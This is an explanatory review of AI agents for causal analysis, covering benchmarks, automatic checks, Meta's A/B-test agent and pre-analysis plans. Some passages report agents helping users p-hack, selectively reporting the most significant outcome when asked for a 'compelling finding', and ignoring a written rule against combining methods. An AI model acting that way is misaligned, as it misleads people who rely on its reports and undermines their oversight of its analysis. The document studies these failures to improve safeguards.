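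Causal-Copilot decides which arrows to trust by repeating the analysis on resampled data and keeping the links that appear consistently. It passes doubtful links to a language model, which is not allowed to overrule the confident ones. In the licence example, the link between the course and licences would appear in nearly every resample, but the organiser needs to know the link's direction, which this consistency does not show.

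*CausalAgent* (Zhu, Chen and Cai, 2026) describes a different system with a similar name, which retrieves passages from causal inference textbooks and uses them to explain its results. A textbook can explain what an algorithm assumes, but it can't show whether a particular dataset meets that assumption. The textbooks' authority may also make the result more convincing than it should be, as in Ashton's confidence laundering.

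The demonstration of CausalAgent uses a well-known dataset on 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells. The system produces a graph and recommends two proteins as priority targets for drug research. A user then asks how intervening on one protein would affect another, and the system answers from the graph and background knowledge. Zhu and colleagues call the system end-to-end, but they report no accuracy test and leave estimating the size of effects to future work, so the drug recommendation rests on one graph.

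### How often do models choose the right method?

Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, in *CauSciBench*, built a benchmark of more than 300 questions from three sources:

- Real questions come from published studies and their data.
- Textbook questions use teaching examples and famous datasets. Acharya and colleagues removed mentions of the method and the estimand, so that a model has to work them out.
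- For synthetic questions, they simulated data from a chosen design and had a GPT model invent column names, a story and a question.

The scoring covers the method, the variables and the estimated effect, which has to be within 5% of the reference. For method choice, Acharya and colleagues use an F1 score, which penalises both using a method where it doesn't belong and missing it where it does. They tried four prompting strategies. A model could answer directly, reason step by step (chain of thought), reason by writing a program (program of thought), or alternate between reasoning and actions such as running code (ReAct). GPT-5 mini's scores for method choice, out of 100, were:

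| Strategy | Real | Textbook | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60.6 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| Chain of thought | 53.8 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| Program of thought | 49.6 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
| ReAct | 51.8 | 82.5 | 65.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped a little on clean data, but answering directly worked best on real studies. Real data have more variables, need more preparation and often come from more complex designs. A developer who tested an agent only on simulated or textbook data would therefore greatly overestimate how well it handles real studies.

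On the real studies, OpenAI's models differed much more in choosing methods than in choosing variables:

| Model | Method | Treatment | Outcome | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17.9 | 83.9 | 92.6 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 77.7 | 95.0 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| o3 | 64.6 | 83.0 | 94.7 | 51.9 |

The strongest model's method score was more than three times the weakest model's, but their scores for controls differed little. Acharya and colleagues found that models, especially smaller ones, often defaulted to ordinary regression. The lay summary of *CauSciBench* describes this as choosing methods that capture correlation instead of causation. Among the stronger models, o3 produced complete code less than half the time under chain of thought and ReAct.

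The requirement that an estimate fall within 5% of the reference effect is strict. One question asks how education affects earnings, using a study by the economist David Card in which the instrument is whether a person's county has a four-year college. The reference answer is 0.132 with a standard error of 0.049, so only estimates between about 0.125 and 0.139 count as correct. That margin is less than a seventh of the standard error, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed half a standard error. A reasonable change of controls could move the estimate outside the accepted range. But a model gets full marks for matching the reference even if the instrument is bad, for example because families who value education choose to live near colleges.

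Shi and colleagues also object that CauSciBench supplies the data and doesn't test whether a model can design the assumptions behind a study. This is true, but many users of an agent already have a data file when they start.

### CAIS against plain prompting

The 2026 paper *Causal AI Scientist* reports that CAIS has the best average performance on CauSciBench across model families, which include GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The paper also acknowledges that some frontier models can excel with other prompting strategies, so CAIS may not improve every model's performance.

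This may be because GPT-4o mini scores poorly on choosing methods, so a fixed tree has many errors to correct, while o3 makes fewer. The tree helps much less with controls, which the language model still has to find. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap further, so CAIS may not do better than asking a leading 2026 model directly. At least four people, including Acharya, worked on both the benchmark and an earlier version of the agent. A test on questions from another group would be more convincing, though the overlap doesn't invalidate the result.

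*Towards Automated Causal Effect Estimation with Self-Evolving AI* uses language models to invent and refine new estimators. None of the 58 human entries to a recent competition beat its best estimator on every measure at once. This approach improves the computation after somebody has settled the design, so it wouldn't help an agent that had adjusted for licences by mistake.

### What can the data check?

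CAIS's main advantage over a plain prompt may be that it checks a method before using it. Every design has some assumptions that an analyst can check this way and others that need evidence from outside the file:

| Design | An analyst can check | The data can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Whether the groups had similar backgrounds, and whether people followed their assignment | Whether one person's treatment affected another's outcome |
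| Covariate adjustment | Whether similar treated and untreated people exist (overlap) | Whether an unmeasured confounder exists |
| Difference-in-differences | Whether earlier trends were similar, and which comparisons get negative weights | Whether the trends would have stayed similar without treatment |
| Instrumental variable | Whether the instrument moves the treatment | Whether it affects the outcome only through the treatment |
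| Regression discontinuity | Whether background variables jump at the cutoff, or cases bunch on one side of it | Whether something unrecorded also changes there |

The assumptions in the right-hand column usually matter most. CAIS's developers recognise this for instruments. The instrument diagnostics program in Causal Agent's source code marks the exclusion restriction as an assumption that "cannot be statistically tested directly" and recommends that a language model review it. With several instruments, the program can test whether they give compatible estimates, but instruments that share a flaw may give the same wrong estimate. The test is impossible with only one instrument, such as the offer of a call.

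An optional part of CAIS has language models propose instruments and then criticise them. It builds on *IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which judged the proposals by their consistency because there was no ground truth. Consistency is some evidence that a proposal is sound, but models can make the same mistake, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek did when they returned the same wrong estimate.

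Sources differ on how high an instrument's F-statistic must be for the instrument to count as strong. CAIS describes an instrument with an F of 10 or more as sufficiently strong. *43 Instrumental Variables*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, calls values above 20 safer. *34.5 Inference*, a section on the same site, cites a 2022 study to recommend an expected F above 142.6 if analysts want to rely on the usual confidence intervals. The offer passes all three thresholds, but an instrument with an F of 12 would pass only the one CAIS uses.

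Placebo tests can provide indirect evidence about some assumptions in the right-hand column. An analyst repeats the analysis with an outcome that the treatment could not have changed, and any apparent effect suggests bias. For the training course, a good choice would be employment in the year before the course. If drivers were more likely both to enrol and to have jobs already, participants would have had a higher employment rate than non-participants before the course began, whereas the rates should be similar if the organisers drew names at random. Adding a column for prior employment could therefore help distinguish these two explanations, which the original table cannot do.

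A placebo outcome can reveal a bias only if the bias affects it too. If a local employer promised jobs to people who enrolled in the course, a test on earlier employment wouldn't detect the bias, because the promise affects only later employment. A placebo treatment is an even weaker test. If an agent replaces the course with a random column, it will normally find no effect, whether or not the original estimate was biased.

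### When a passed test means little

A test can also miss a problem because the dataset is too small. For example, difference-in-differences gave −4 points for the calls that began only in the northern region. If churn in the north had already been falling 2 points a year faster than in the south, half of that estimate would come from the earlier trend, and the true effect of the calls would be −2 points.

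An agent could check for this by comparing the regions' changes in the year before the calls. With about 1,700 customers per region each year, the standard error of this comparison is about 2 points, as large as the difference the agent needs to find. The test would detect the problem only about 17% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent could truthfully report that earlier trends did not differ significantly, and many readers would think this confirms parallel trends.

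The confidence interval is more informative. If the agent estimated the earlier difference at −2, the 95% interval would run from about −6 to +2. That interval includes −4, so the old trend could account for the whole apparent effect of the calls. The company would need about eight times as many customers to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem.

Keeping only the analyses that pass can make the bias slightly worse. The last year before the calls is both the end of the earlier trend and the baseline for measuring the effect. If churn in the north is unusually high that year by chance, the earlier fall looks smaller and the later fall looks larger. If chance variation is independent from year to year, the estimates from analyses that pass would average about −4.3, compared with −4 for all analyses and a true effect of −2.

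### Changing the method after a failed check

In Causal Agent's source code, when a method fails a check, the method validator runs the tree again without that method and passes on the new choice. It does not check the new method's assumptions at that point. If no other method is left, it still recommends the failed one and records the problem.

In a worked example from CAIS's documentation, a user wants to know how education affects wages, and the proposed instrument is month of birth. The F-statistic is only 3.2, so CAIS rejects the instrument and switches to regression with controls. The regression assumes that nothing unmeasured, such as ability, affects both education and wages, but analysts normally look for an instrument because they doubt that assumption. The switch also changes the estimand, from the effect on people whose schooling depends on their birth month to an average effect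 over a wider group. The documentation includes advice to acknowledge these limits and try other specifications, but a reader may notice only that the new confidence interval is narrower.

One alternative is to keep the instrument and report an Anderson-Rubin interval, which remains valid when the instrument is weak. The interval may be very wide or even unbounded, which would correctly show that the data contain little information about the effect. *ivDiag*, a free R package, calculates this interval and several measures of instrument strength.

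Switching methods can also keep the error that made the check fail. Suppose the organisers drew names at random and the course included driving lessons, so the right answer is 24. If the language model lists licences as a covariate, the tree selects regression with covariates, which gives 0. A balance check would then find that 80% of participants have a licence, compared with 20% of non-participants. If CAIS treats this as a failure, it drops regression and moves to matching or weighting on licences, which also gives 0. It can't switch to the simple difference, which gives the correct 24, because the tree considers that method only for experiments without covariates.

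Even a sensible switch between methods depends on the data. If the F-statistic is close to 10, one sample could lead to an instrumental-variable estimate and another sample from the same population to a regression. The final confidence interval is calculated as if the method had been fixed in advance, so it leaves out this source of variation.

CAIS limits the problem by running its checks before it computes the effect, so it can't reject a method because the user would dislike the estimate. Its rules are largely explicit, so an analyst could repeat the entire procedure, including the checks and any switch of method, on many resampled versions of the data and report how much the final answer varies. This would measure the instability but would not detect a bias that every version shares.

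### How wrong would an assumption have to be?

Some assumptions can't be tested at all, but an analyst can still calculate how far they would have to fail before the conclusion changed. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the support-call experiment, the offer lowered churn by 4 points and 40% of customers accepted. If the message itself changed churn by $\gamma$ points, the effect of a call on those who took it is

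$$\frac{-4-\gamma}{0.4}$$

The estimated effect of the call is −10 points if the message itself had no effect on churn, and −5 points if the message lowered churn by 2 points. The call would have no effect only if the message accounted for the full 4-point drop. A manager who has read the message may be able to judge whether that is plausible. ivDiag includes tests of this kind, which allow an instrument to have a small direct effect on the outcome.

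The calculation also shows why estimates from weak instruments are easily biased. If only 5% of customers had accepted and the offer had lowered churn by half a point, the estimate would again be −10. A message that lowered churn by half a point would then account for the whole estimate.

Analysts can do the same for an unmeasured confounder. In a simple case, the bias equals the difference in how common the confounder is between the two groups, multiplied by its effect on the outcome. Suppose the training file had no column for licences, and the agent could report only the raw difference of 24 points. A hidden factor that was 20 points more common among participants and raised employment by 20 points would explain only 4 of those 24 points. One that was 60 points more common and raised employment by 40 points would explain all of them.

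When drivers were more likely to enrol, licences had exactly those values, yet many people would find a hidden factor that strong implausible and conclude that the course worked. Sensitivity analysis therefore replaces a yes-or-no assumption with a judgement about how strong a hidden factor could be. That judgement can also be wrong, and an agent biased towards pleasing the organiser could consider only weak confounders. The analysis does help the organiser look for a specific kind of trait, one that is far more common among participants and makes a large difference to finding work. Someone who knows that the course was out of town might then think of driving.

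## What can fixed code and run-time checks catch?

Some wrong causal estimates come from ordinary mistakes with data. Suppose people got their licences before the job-training course, so the right estimate is 0, and the agent correctly plans to adjust for licences. The file records them as "Y" and "N", but the agent's code looks for "yes". It finds no licence holders, so the regression drops the variable, and the agent reports an estimate of 24 points that it says is adjusted for licences. A program that checks each step as the agent works could catch this mistake without a causal graph or any knowledge of the course.

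### Rejecting a step that contradicts the data

*Fail Loudly* (September 2026) presents such a program for general data analysis, called RADAR. The agent uses eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a database query or submitting an answer. It must declare the inputs of each operation, and RADAR records the result. RADAR also records how much of the data the agent has seen, because a value missing from a preview may appear further down the file.

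For example, suppose a user asks about American sales, and the agent filters the rows for "United States". The column holds only "USA" and "Canada", so the query would run but find nothing. RADAR rejects the filter and shows the agent the two values, but only if an earlier inspection listed every value in the column. Let $d$ be the number of different values in the column, $L$ the list that the inspection returned, and $\tau$ the maximum number of values RADAR will enumerate. The list is complete if

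$$0 < d \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |L| = |\mathrm{set}(L)| = d$$

In other words, the list has exactly $d$ entries and no repeats. Here $d$ is 2 and the list has two entries, so "United States" can't be in the column. If the column held 40 countries and the agent had seen only these two, the condition would fail and RADAR would let the query run.

The check detects impossible values but misses wrong values that are possible. If a few rows contained "United States" and the rest contained "USA", a filter for "United States" would pass the check and the agent would lose most of the sales.

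Other checks reject column names that don't exist and flag merges of two tables that have no rule for matching rows. In one task, an agent without these checks had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It combined every row of one with every row of the other and returned a neat table of 25 rows. RADAR rejected the same merge, and its agent then matched the rows by rank. When a result is suspicious but could be correct, such as an empty table from a query, RADAR sends feedback and leaves the decision to the agent.

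### Which errors disappeared?

RADAR's developers compared it with DS-STAR, an earlier agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. On 405 of these (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no failure.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no result | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
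| Silent errors, as a share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, such as a bad merge | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, such as the wrong rows | 17.6% | 15.6% |

RADAR made 29% fewer silent errors, but more than a quarter of its delivered results were still silently wrong. The real share may be higher, because the audit covered only results that scored zero and some tasks give partial credit.

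Judging by the percentages, wrong transformations fell from about 120 to 38, roughly 70% of the total improvement. Errors of scope or selection fell only from about 171 to 161. A bad merge often leaves evidence, such as 25 rows where there should be five, but a query on the wrong rows can look just like one on the right rows.

The checks also account for only part of the improvement. When the developers switched off validation, feedback and automatic repair, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they instead gave the agent only basic file information at the start, with no extracts from the files, silent errors rose to 409, about the same as for DS-STAR. Showing the agent what is in the files seems to reduce silent errors at least as much as the checks do.

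### What carries over to causal questions?

These benchmarks mostly test whether agents can find, combine and calculate with the right data. A causal analysis needs the same preparation, so checks like RADAR's should help with errors such as the search for "yes", though they would need some additions. For example, the query in ORCA's sample log that repeated frequent buyers would pass a check for a missing matching rule, but it would fail a check that each customer appears only once in the final table.

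Errors in the research design are harder to catch this way. In the licence example, the records are consistent with both regressions. An agent can also leave out a confounder without using an invalid column name or value. In one question from Sawarni and colleagues' benchmark, the reference design adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country, but the two answers they examined adjusted for nothing. A check on column names and values would miss this omission because an empty list of adjustment variables has no entries to check.

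*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) found a similar limit for checks on factory simulations built by agents. Checking that each simulation could be built and run caught none of 30 silent errors. Eight checks on the simulation's behaviour, such as whether items vanished along the way, flagged 16 of them but missed the errors that came from misreading the specification. These checks might catch fewer errors in new work, because the researchers wrote them knowing how the agents had failed, and half of the errors were the same mistake about an operator's break.

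Fixed code can check part of a causal design if somebody has supplied the causal graph. It can work out in milliseconds whether a set of control variables blocks every non-causal path. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) asked models for eight answers to each question about a graph and used code to select the one that passed the most checks. The selected answer was correct 42.1% of the time, compared with about 31% for the most common of the eight. The models were fairly small, and in many cases none of their eight answers was valid.

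For the training course, the verdict would depend on which way the organiser drew the arrow between the course and licences. The code can't check whether that direction is right, and Vaidya and colleagues point out that leaving out a single confounding arrow can reverse the verdict.

### A warning is not enough

A check helps only if something happens when it fails. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found that 11 of 15 public research databases can ignore part of a request and still return a plausible number.

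Suppose an agent queries the support-call company's database for the number of customers who got an offer, left, and had taken a call. The correct count is 20, but the database ignores the last condition and returns 100, so churn among the 200 customers who took a call appears to be 50% instead of 10%. To catch this, the software that runs the agent's queries also requests the number who got an offer and left without having taken a call, and the total number who got an offer and left. The first two counts must add up to the third, as they do when the database works correctly (20 + 80 = 100). The faulty database returns 100 for all three queries, so the first two counts add up to 200 and the check fails.

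Dip and colleagues tested several responses to a failed check with seven open-weight models:

| What happened after a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The agent got a warning | 70.1% |
| The agent got a warning and could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The software withheld the number | 1.7% |

The agents often mentioned the warning and reported lower confidence, but most still gave the wrong number. Allowing them to give no answer greatly reduced wrong answers on average, though one model still gave a wrong number 59% of the time. Withholding the number worked for every model, and it reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% with three versions of GPT-5.6. The drawback is that the agent usually gives no answer when the database is faulty.

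This approach would be hard to apply to most causal assumptions. Dip and colleagues withhold a number only when a failed check proves that the database did not answer the request, and otherwise send a warning. A difference in trends before treatment or a failed placebo test rarely proves that an estimate is wrong, so software following their rule would only warn the agent, which might report the estimate anyway. Allowing the answer "cannot be determined" is easier to transfer, since an agent could also give that answer when the data do not identify an effect.

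Shi and colleagues use a second agent to interpret such results. One agent calls ready-made functions for methods such as difference-in-differences, and the second looks for failed diagnostics in the output. The second agent's instructions include a warning that language models often misinterpret statistical feedback. It also checks whether the code used the planned method, a check that fixed code could do more reliably.

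### An agent that doesn't do the arithmetic

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes lessons from building and running ABTest Agent, which helps Meta's staff with A/B tests (randomised experiments on changes to a product). The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but fixed code computes every number the agent reports. People decide whether to launch the product change.

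For example, a team can ask an agent for a report on its experiment every morning. The agent first looks up the dates that have data, then requests results for those dates from an analysis tool. The tool rejects any date outside the experiment before it calculates anything. The agent also has to retrieve the experiment's health checks. A separate program then assembles the report and stops with an error if a section is missing or empty, or if a table or figure does not link to the output of an analysis tool. The agent has to fix the report before anyone receives it.

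These rules should keep made-up numbers out of the tables and prevent a crashed analysis from leaving a gap that nobody notices. But the model still writes the text around the tables, so it could attach the wrong estimand to a correct number.

A fixed rule can choose part of the wording too. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes agents that test medical hypotheses using scans. Its rule labels a hypothesis "supported" if the result is significant in the predicted direction. If the result isn't significant, the label is "refuted" when the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and "underpowered" otherwise. Such a rule would avoid the mistake Balani and Panda's model made when it described a null result from a small study as credible. However, Stoffl and colleagues used the labels to score the agents and didn't show the agents the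 labels, so they didn't test whether the labels improve reports. The rule also ignores confounding, so it would label the raw 24-point difference in the training data "supported".

### What Meta observed

The agent gave worse answers where these rules didn't apply. When Daley and colleagues connected it to an internal question-and-answer forum, which has no report template and no tool outputs to cite, another language model judged its answers correct meaningfully less often. They don't report the size of the drop, but they call it the clearest evidence that the rules work. The comparison could be confounded, though, because forum questions may also be harder than requests for results.

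The agent has 97 sets of instructions for particular tasks and loads those it selects as relevant. If it fails to load the instructions for a necessary check, no error message appears.

The agent also helped some people p-hack, and in some sessions it recommended techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. One user asked whether the treatment had a significant effect in any seven-day period. Another named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked for valid reasons to exclude it. Requests like these occasionally succeeded.

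Fixed code doesn't help here, because it would compute every seven-day result correctly. A 28-day experiment has 22 such periods, including four that don't overlap with each other. If the daily results are independent, those four alone carry the same 18.5% risk of a false positive as any four independent tests. The user can then report a correct, fully sourced number from one period without mentioning the other 21.

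Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, and for exclusions added or experiments extended after somebody saw the results. Such searches are fine for finding a bug, but the company should base a launch decision on the metrics, success criteria and duration it chose before the experiment. Because the audit happens after a session ends, a team could already have acted on the result.

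Their published evidence makes it hard to judge how well any of this works. They report that 45% of requests are for results and analysis, but they don't report an error rate, the total number of sessions, the number of p-hacking incidents, or the number of sessions the audit flagged. In their one controlled comparison, the report template made repeated reports more similar, but not necessarily more accurate.

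### Correct numbers with the wrong meaning

Recording a number's provenance (where it came from) does not guarantee that the number means what the agent says. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents about company filings and traced the numbers in their answers. In one case, GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares of a company. The number was in the filing, but it was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Across the three agents, 68–82% of the claims that failed a check involved a correctly copied number or correct arithmetic with the wrong meaning. Such errors affected 5–15% of all scored claims, but a check that only looks for the number in the source would have accepted them.

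Labels can also be wrong before the fixed code receives them. In the training example, swapped labels would turn +24 into −24. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that tools returned to agents, for example by swapping the treatment and control labels. Various alterations lowered a GPT model's success rate on 118 tasks by 26–39 percentage points. Rerunning the analysis helped when the alteration happened only once, but it wouldn't help if the labels were wrong in the company's own records.

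A fully traced comparison can be confounded even when the labels are correct and the experiment is randomised. Suppose a website tests a new page by showing it to 10% of its 10,000 new visitors on Friday and, when nothing breaks, to 50% of another 10,000 on Saturday. Visitors buy less at weekends, and most of those who see the new page come on Saturday, so pooling the two days biases the comparison against the new page.

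| | Old page: visitors | Old page: bought | New page: visitors | New page: bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |
| Saturday | 5,000 | 200 (4%) | 5,000 | 250 (5%) |
| Both days | 14,000 | 1,100 (7.9%) | 6,000 | 370 (6.2%) |

The new page did better on both days, but in the totals it appears to have lowered purchases by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.4). The day is a confounder because most visitors who saw the new page came on Saturday, when fewer people buy. Every number in the bottom row comes from correct code and real records, so a report with this comparison could pass a check for complete sections and sources.

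*Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* reports that Microsoft's experimenters found this effect makes it easy to pick the wrong winner. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulates two million visitors. The frequent visitors tend to arrive early and prefer the new page. An experimenter who shows the new page to 10% of visitors for the whole experiment correctly keeps the old page. Another who raises that share to 50% halfway through launches the new page, even though it is worse overall.

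The correction is to compare the pages within each day and weight each day by its share of all visitors. In the example, the new page gets 8.5% and the old one 7%, so the effect is +1.5 percentage points. Fixed code could apply this correction whenever the share of visitors who see the new page changes, because the company records the date and the page each visitor saw. Meta's platform may already do so, since nine of the agent's instruction sets concern how people are assigned to groups.

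## Does writing the analysis plan first prevent silent errors?

The last example requires comparing website visitors within each day, which software can do only if somebody has decided that it should. Analysts can write down such decisions before they see any results. The agent then has less room to choose an analysis because of the answer that analysis gives, and a reader can compare the report with the plan.

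Ashton proposes a plan of this kind, the Analysis Contract, for organisations that run causal analyses with AI but have no methodologist to consult. The analyst completes three parts before asking the AI to estimate anything:

1. The method-data contract lists what the chosen method requires of the data.
2. For the data audit, the analyst checks the dataset against that list, finds out who processed the data and how, and plots the outcome over time for each group.
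3. In the pre-commitment statement, the analyst names one primary specification, the findings that would count against the result, and what the report will disclose whatever happens. The analyst also declares whether the team has a stake in the answer.

Each requirement in the first part has a rating. A "stop" means the analyst must get other data, choose another method or present the results as descriptive. A "flag" means the analyst can continue only with a documented sensitivity analysis. A "branch" leads to further requirements. For example, if regions start treatment at different times, the analyst must consider the newer estimators, which would have prevented the estimate of −0.5 in the two-region example.

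Ashton had not tested the contract in the field when she published it in May 2026, so nobody knows how many errors it prevents.

### A contract for the northern support calls

Suppose the company that started support calls in its northern region has records from two earlier years. A short contract for a difference-in-differences analysis could look like this:

| Requirement | What the company finds | Rating |
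|---|---|---|
| Both regions record churn in the same way | Both count a customer as lost after 90 days without a payment | Met |
| One region had no calls | The south had none | Met |
| Treatment has a single starting date | All northern offices began in January | Met (otherwise a branch) |
| The analyst can inspect earlier trends | Two earlier years give only one earlier change per region | Flag |
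| Nothing else changed in just one region | The file can't show this, but the regional managers know of nothing | Met, on their word |

Ashton considers parallel trends untestable with two earlier periods, so a stricter analyst might treat the fourth row as a stop. If the company continues, it could commit to the following:

- **Primary specification:** the northern change in churn minus the southern change, from the last year before the calls to the first year with them.
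- **Grounds for distrust:** the 95% confidence interval for the difference in earlier trends includes a gap as large as the estimated effect.
- **Reporting:** every specification the agent runs, and the fact that the team in charge of the calls requested the analysis.

Suppose again that the company has about 1,700 customers per region and finds that churn in the north was already falling 2 points a year faster than in the south. The interval around that difference includes −4 points, the estimated effect of the calls, so the company has to report that the earlier trend could explain the estimate.

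If the company had agreed to distrust the estimate only if the earlier difference was statistically significant, it would have reported −4 as the effect of the calls. Ashton's example of a warning sign is a plot that shows divergence before the programme began. She doesn't specify how much divergence counts, and a team hoping for good news could dismiss 2 points as small.

With the stricter rule, the company can also see that it has too little data before it sees any results. At this sample size, the interval extends about 4 points on either side of the estimate, so even if the earlier trends had matched exactly, the company could barely have ruled out a 4-point gap.

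### Older kinds of plan

Ashton adapts her contract from plans that researchers already use. In clinical trials, a statistical analysis plan fixes the estimator, the handling of missing data and the adjustment for multiple tests before the researchers learn who received which treatment. Social scientists register a pre-analysis plan, with their hypotheses and methods, before they collect data. Both kinds of plan rely on a trained analyst to choose a suitable method. Ashton can't rely on one, so she adds a checklist of what each method needs.

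Her other main source is the Causal Roadmap, a procedure for studies in health and policy. Researchers first state a causal model and the effect they want to estimate, then assess whether the data can identify that effect, and only then estimate it. This addresses both the choice of design and the temptation to pick a favourable result.

Target trial emulation, which epidemiologists use for data without randomisation, has a similar purpose. The analyst first describes the randomised trial that would answer the question, including who could enter, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would start and which outcome it would measure. They then imitate each part as closely as the records allow.

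Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, 10% of the remaining customers leave in each half of the year, and support calls don't affect who leaves. By July, 100 customers have left. The company then calls 450 of the remaining 900, and by the end of the year, 45 of the customers it called and 45 of those it didn't call have left.

An agent that compares everyone who got a call that year with everyone who didn't will find churn of 10% (45 of 450) against 26.4% (145 of 550). The calls seem to work because customers had to stay until July to get one. A trial would have enrolled customers in July, so an agent that imitates a trial would compare only customers who were still there in July. It would find churn of 10% (45 of 450) in both groups, and therefore no effect.

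### Do plans reduce p-hacking?

In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised experiments. The articles appeared in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. If researchers p-hack, unusually many results should fall just on the significant side of the 5% threshold.

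Preregistering an experiment made little difference. Among results close to the significance threshold, those from preregistered experiments were 1.8 percentage points less likely to be significant, with a standard error of 2.7. A detailed plan seemed to matter more. Among preregistered experiments, results from those with a full plan were 6 to 14 points less likely to be just significant than results from those without one, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five comparisons.

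Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much journals favour significant results:

| Experiments | How many times likelier a significant result was to be published |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered without a full plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a full plan | 1.38 |

The difference between 2.09 and 1.38 overstates the effect of plans, because preregistered experiments without a plan did worse than experiments that were not preregistered. Compared with experiments that were not preregistered, the improvement is from 1.67 to 1.38. Researchers also chose whether to write a plan, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

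The published version, *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), concludes that preregistrations often have no plan or too little detail to limit what researchers do later. Researchers also don't always follow their plans. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study of registered social science experiments in which about 40% of the published studies left out some experimental conditions and about 70% left out some outcomes.

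These studies were randomized experiments, so they provide evidence about selective reporting but hardly any about wrong designs. Plans might help more in other kinds of research. In earlier work with the same method, Brodeur and colleagues found that significant results from instrumental-variable studies were 4.72 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. But plans for such studies are rare, so there is little evidence on whether the plans help.

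### What agents do with an incomplete plan

*Inference after coding agents* shows that specifying only the statistical method in advance does little to prevent false positives. The researchers simulated experiments on a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome. They told the agent to use a regression with robust standard errors, but let it choose the outcome, the follow-up date and the sample. When asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value below 0.05 on 97 of 99 datasets. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5.

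A single test chosen in advance would be significant by chance about 5% of the time. The data had nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. If all 18 tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 60% of the time. GPT-6-Luna's rate was 98%, which suggests that it also searched through samples or control variables.

Choosing the test in advance also made it easier to detect a real effect. When the researchers gave the programme a 6.2-point effect on employment after 12 months, the pre-specified test detected it in 78.8% of datasets. Their own correction, which reruns the agent on parts of the data to measure how much the results influenced its choice, detected an effect in 49.5%.

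However, the researchers knew which outcome to test because they had created the effect. The programme changed only four of the 18 measured outcomes, so a user who had committed to testing one of the other 14 would have missed the effect. The user could still explore the remaining outcomes afterwards, as long as the report labels those results exploratory.

An agent's own plan may not restrain it much, because the agent can still choose which of the planned results to report. In another test, researchers asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. The agent decided early on to run the same regression on six outcomes, which it called a "breadth check", and then reported the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". In reruns on parts of the data, the agent was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was at least as significant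 as the original. The correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

Agents can also disregard a written rule. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) gave an agent about 835 words of instructions for improving a method that combines economic forecasts. The agent could edit one script but not the scoring program, and a log recorded all 661 attempts over three searches. The instructions told the agent not to combine the method with others, but the software didn't enforce this rule. All three searches departed from the original method to some degree, partly because the instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" when progress stalled.

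Shin then scored the final scripts once on later data that the agent had never had access to. Two did better than a simple average of the forecasts. The third had beaten the average by 19% during the search, but its errors on the later data were 9% larger than the average's. This kind of check can reveal that an agent has fitted its analysis too closely to one dataset. But causal estimates, unlike forecasts, have no known outcome to be compared with. If drivers are more likely than other people to enrol in the job-training course every year, the misleading 24-point difference will appear in next year's data too.

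None of these experiments gave agents the same causal question with and without a complete plan, so they don't show how much a good plan would help.

### When the plan is wrong

A plan stops an agent from changing the design to suit the results, but it doesn't make the design right. When Zhang and colleagues had models commit to a design before seeing any data, a quarter of the designs still had a critical mismatch with the reference.

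Suppose the course organiser approves a plan to adjust for licences, and the agent follows it and reports 0. If the course taught people to drive, the right answer is 24. The plan makes the mistake harder to correct, because changing the answer from 0 to 24 after seeing the results looks like p-hacking. Readers may also trust the 0 more because the agent followed a plan written in advance.

The organiser should therefore be able to change the plan, but the report should give both estimates and the reason for the change. Licence dates are a good reason, unlike disappointment with the first result, because they would justify the change whichever estimate the organiser preferred.

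Ashton intends her questions for people without statistical training, but some are harder to answer than others. For matching, the analyst has to record which variables are available, whether similar treated and untreated people exist, and whether the available variables explain who got the treatment. An organiser can look up the variables and ask an agent to compute whether similar people exist, but the third item is the assumption that experts argue about.

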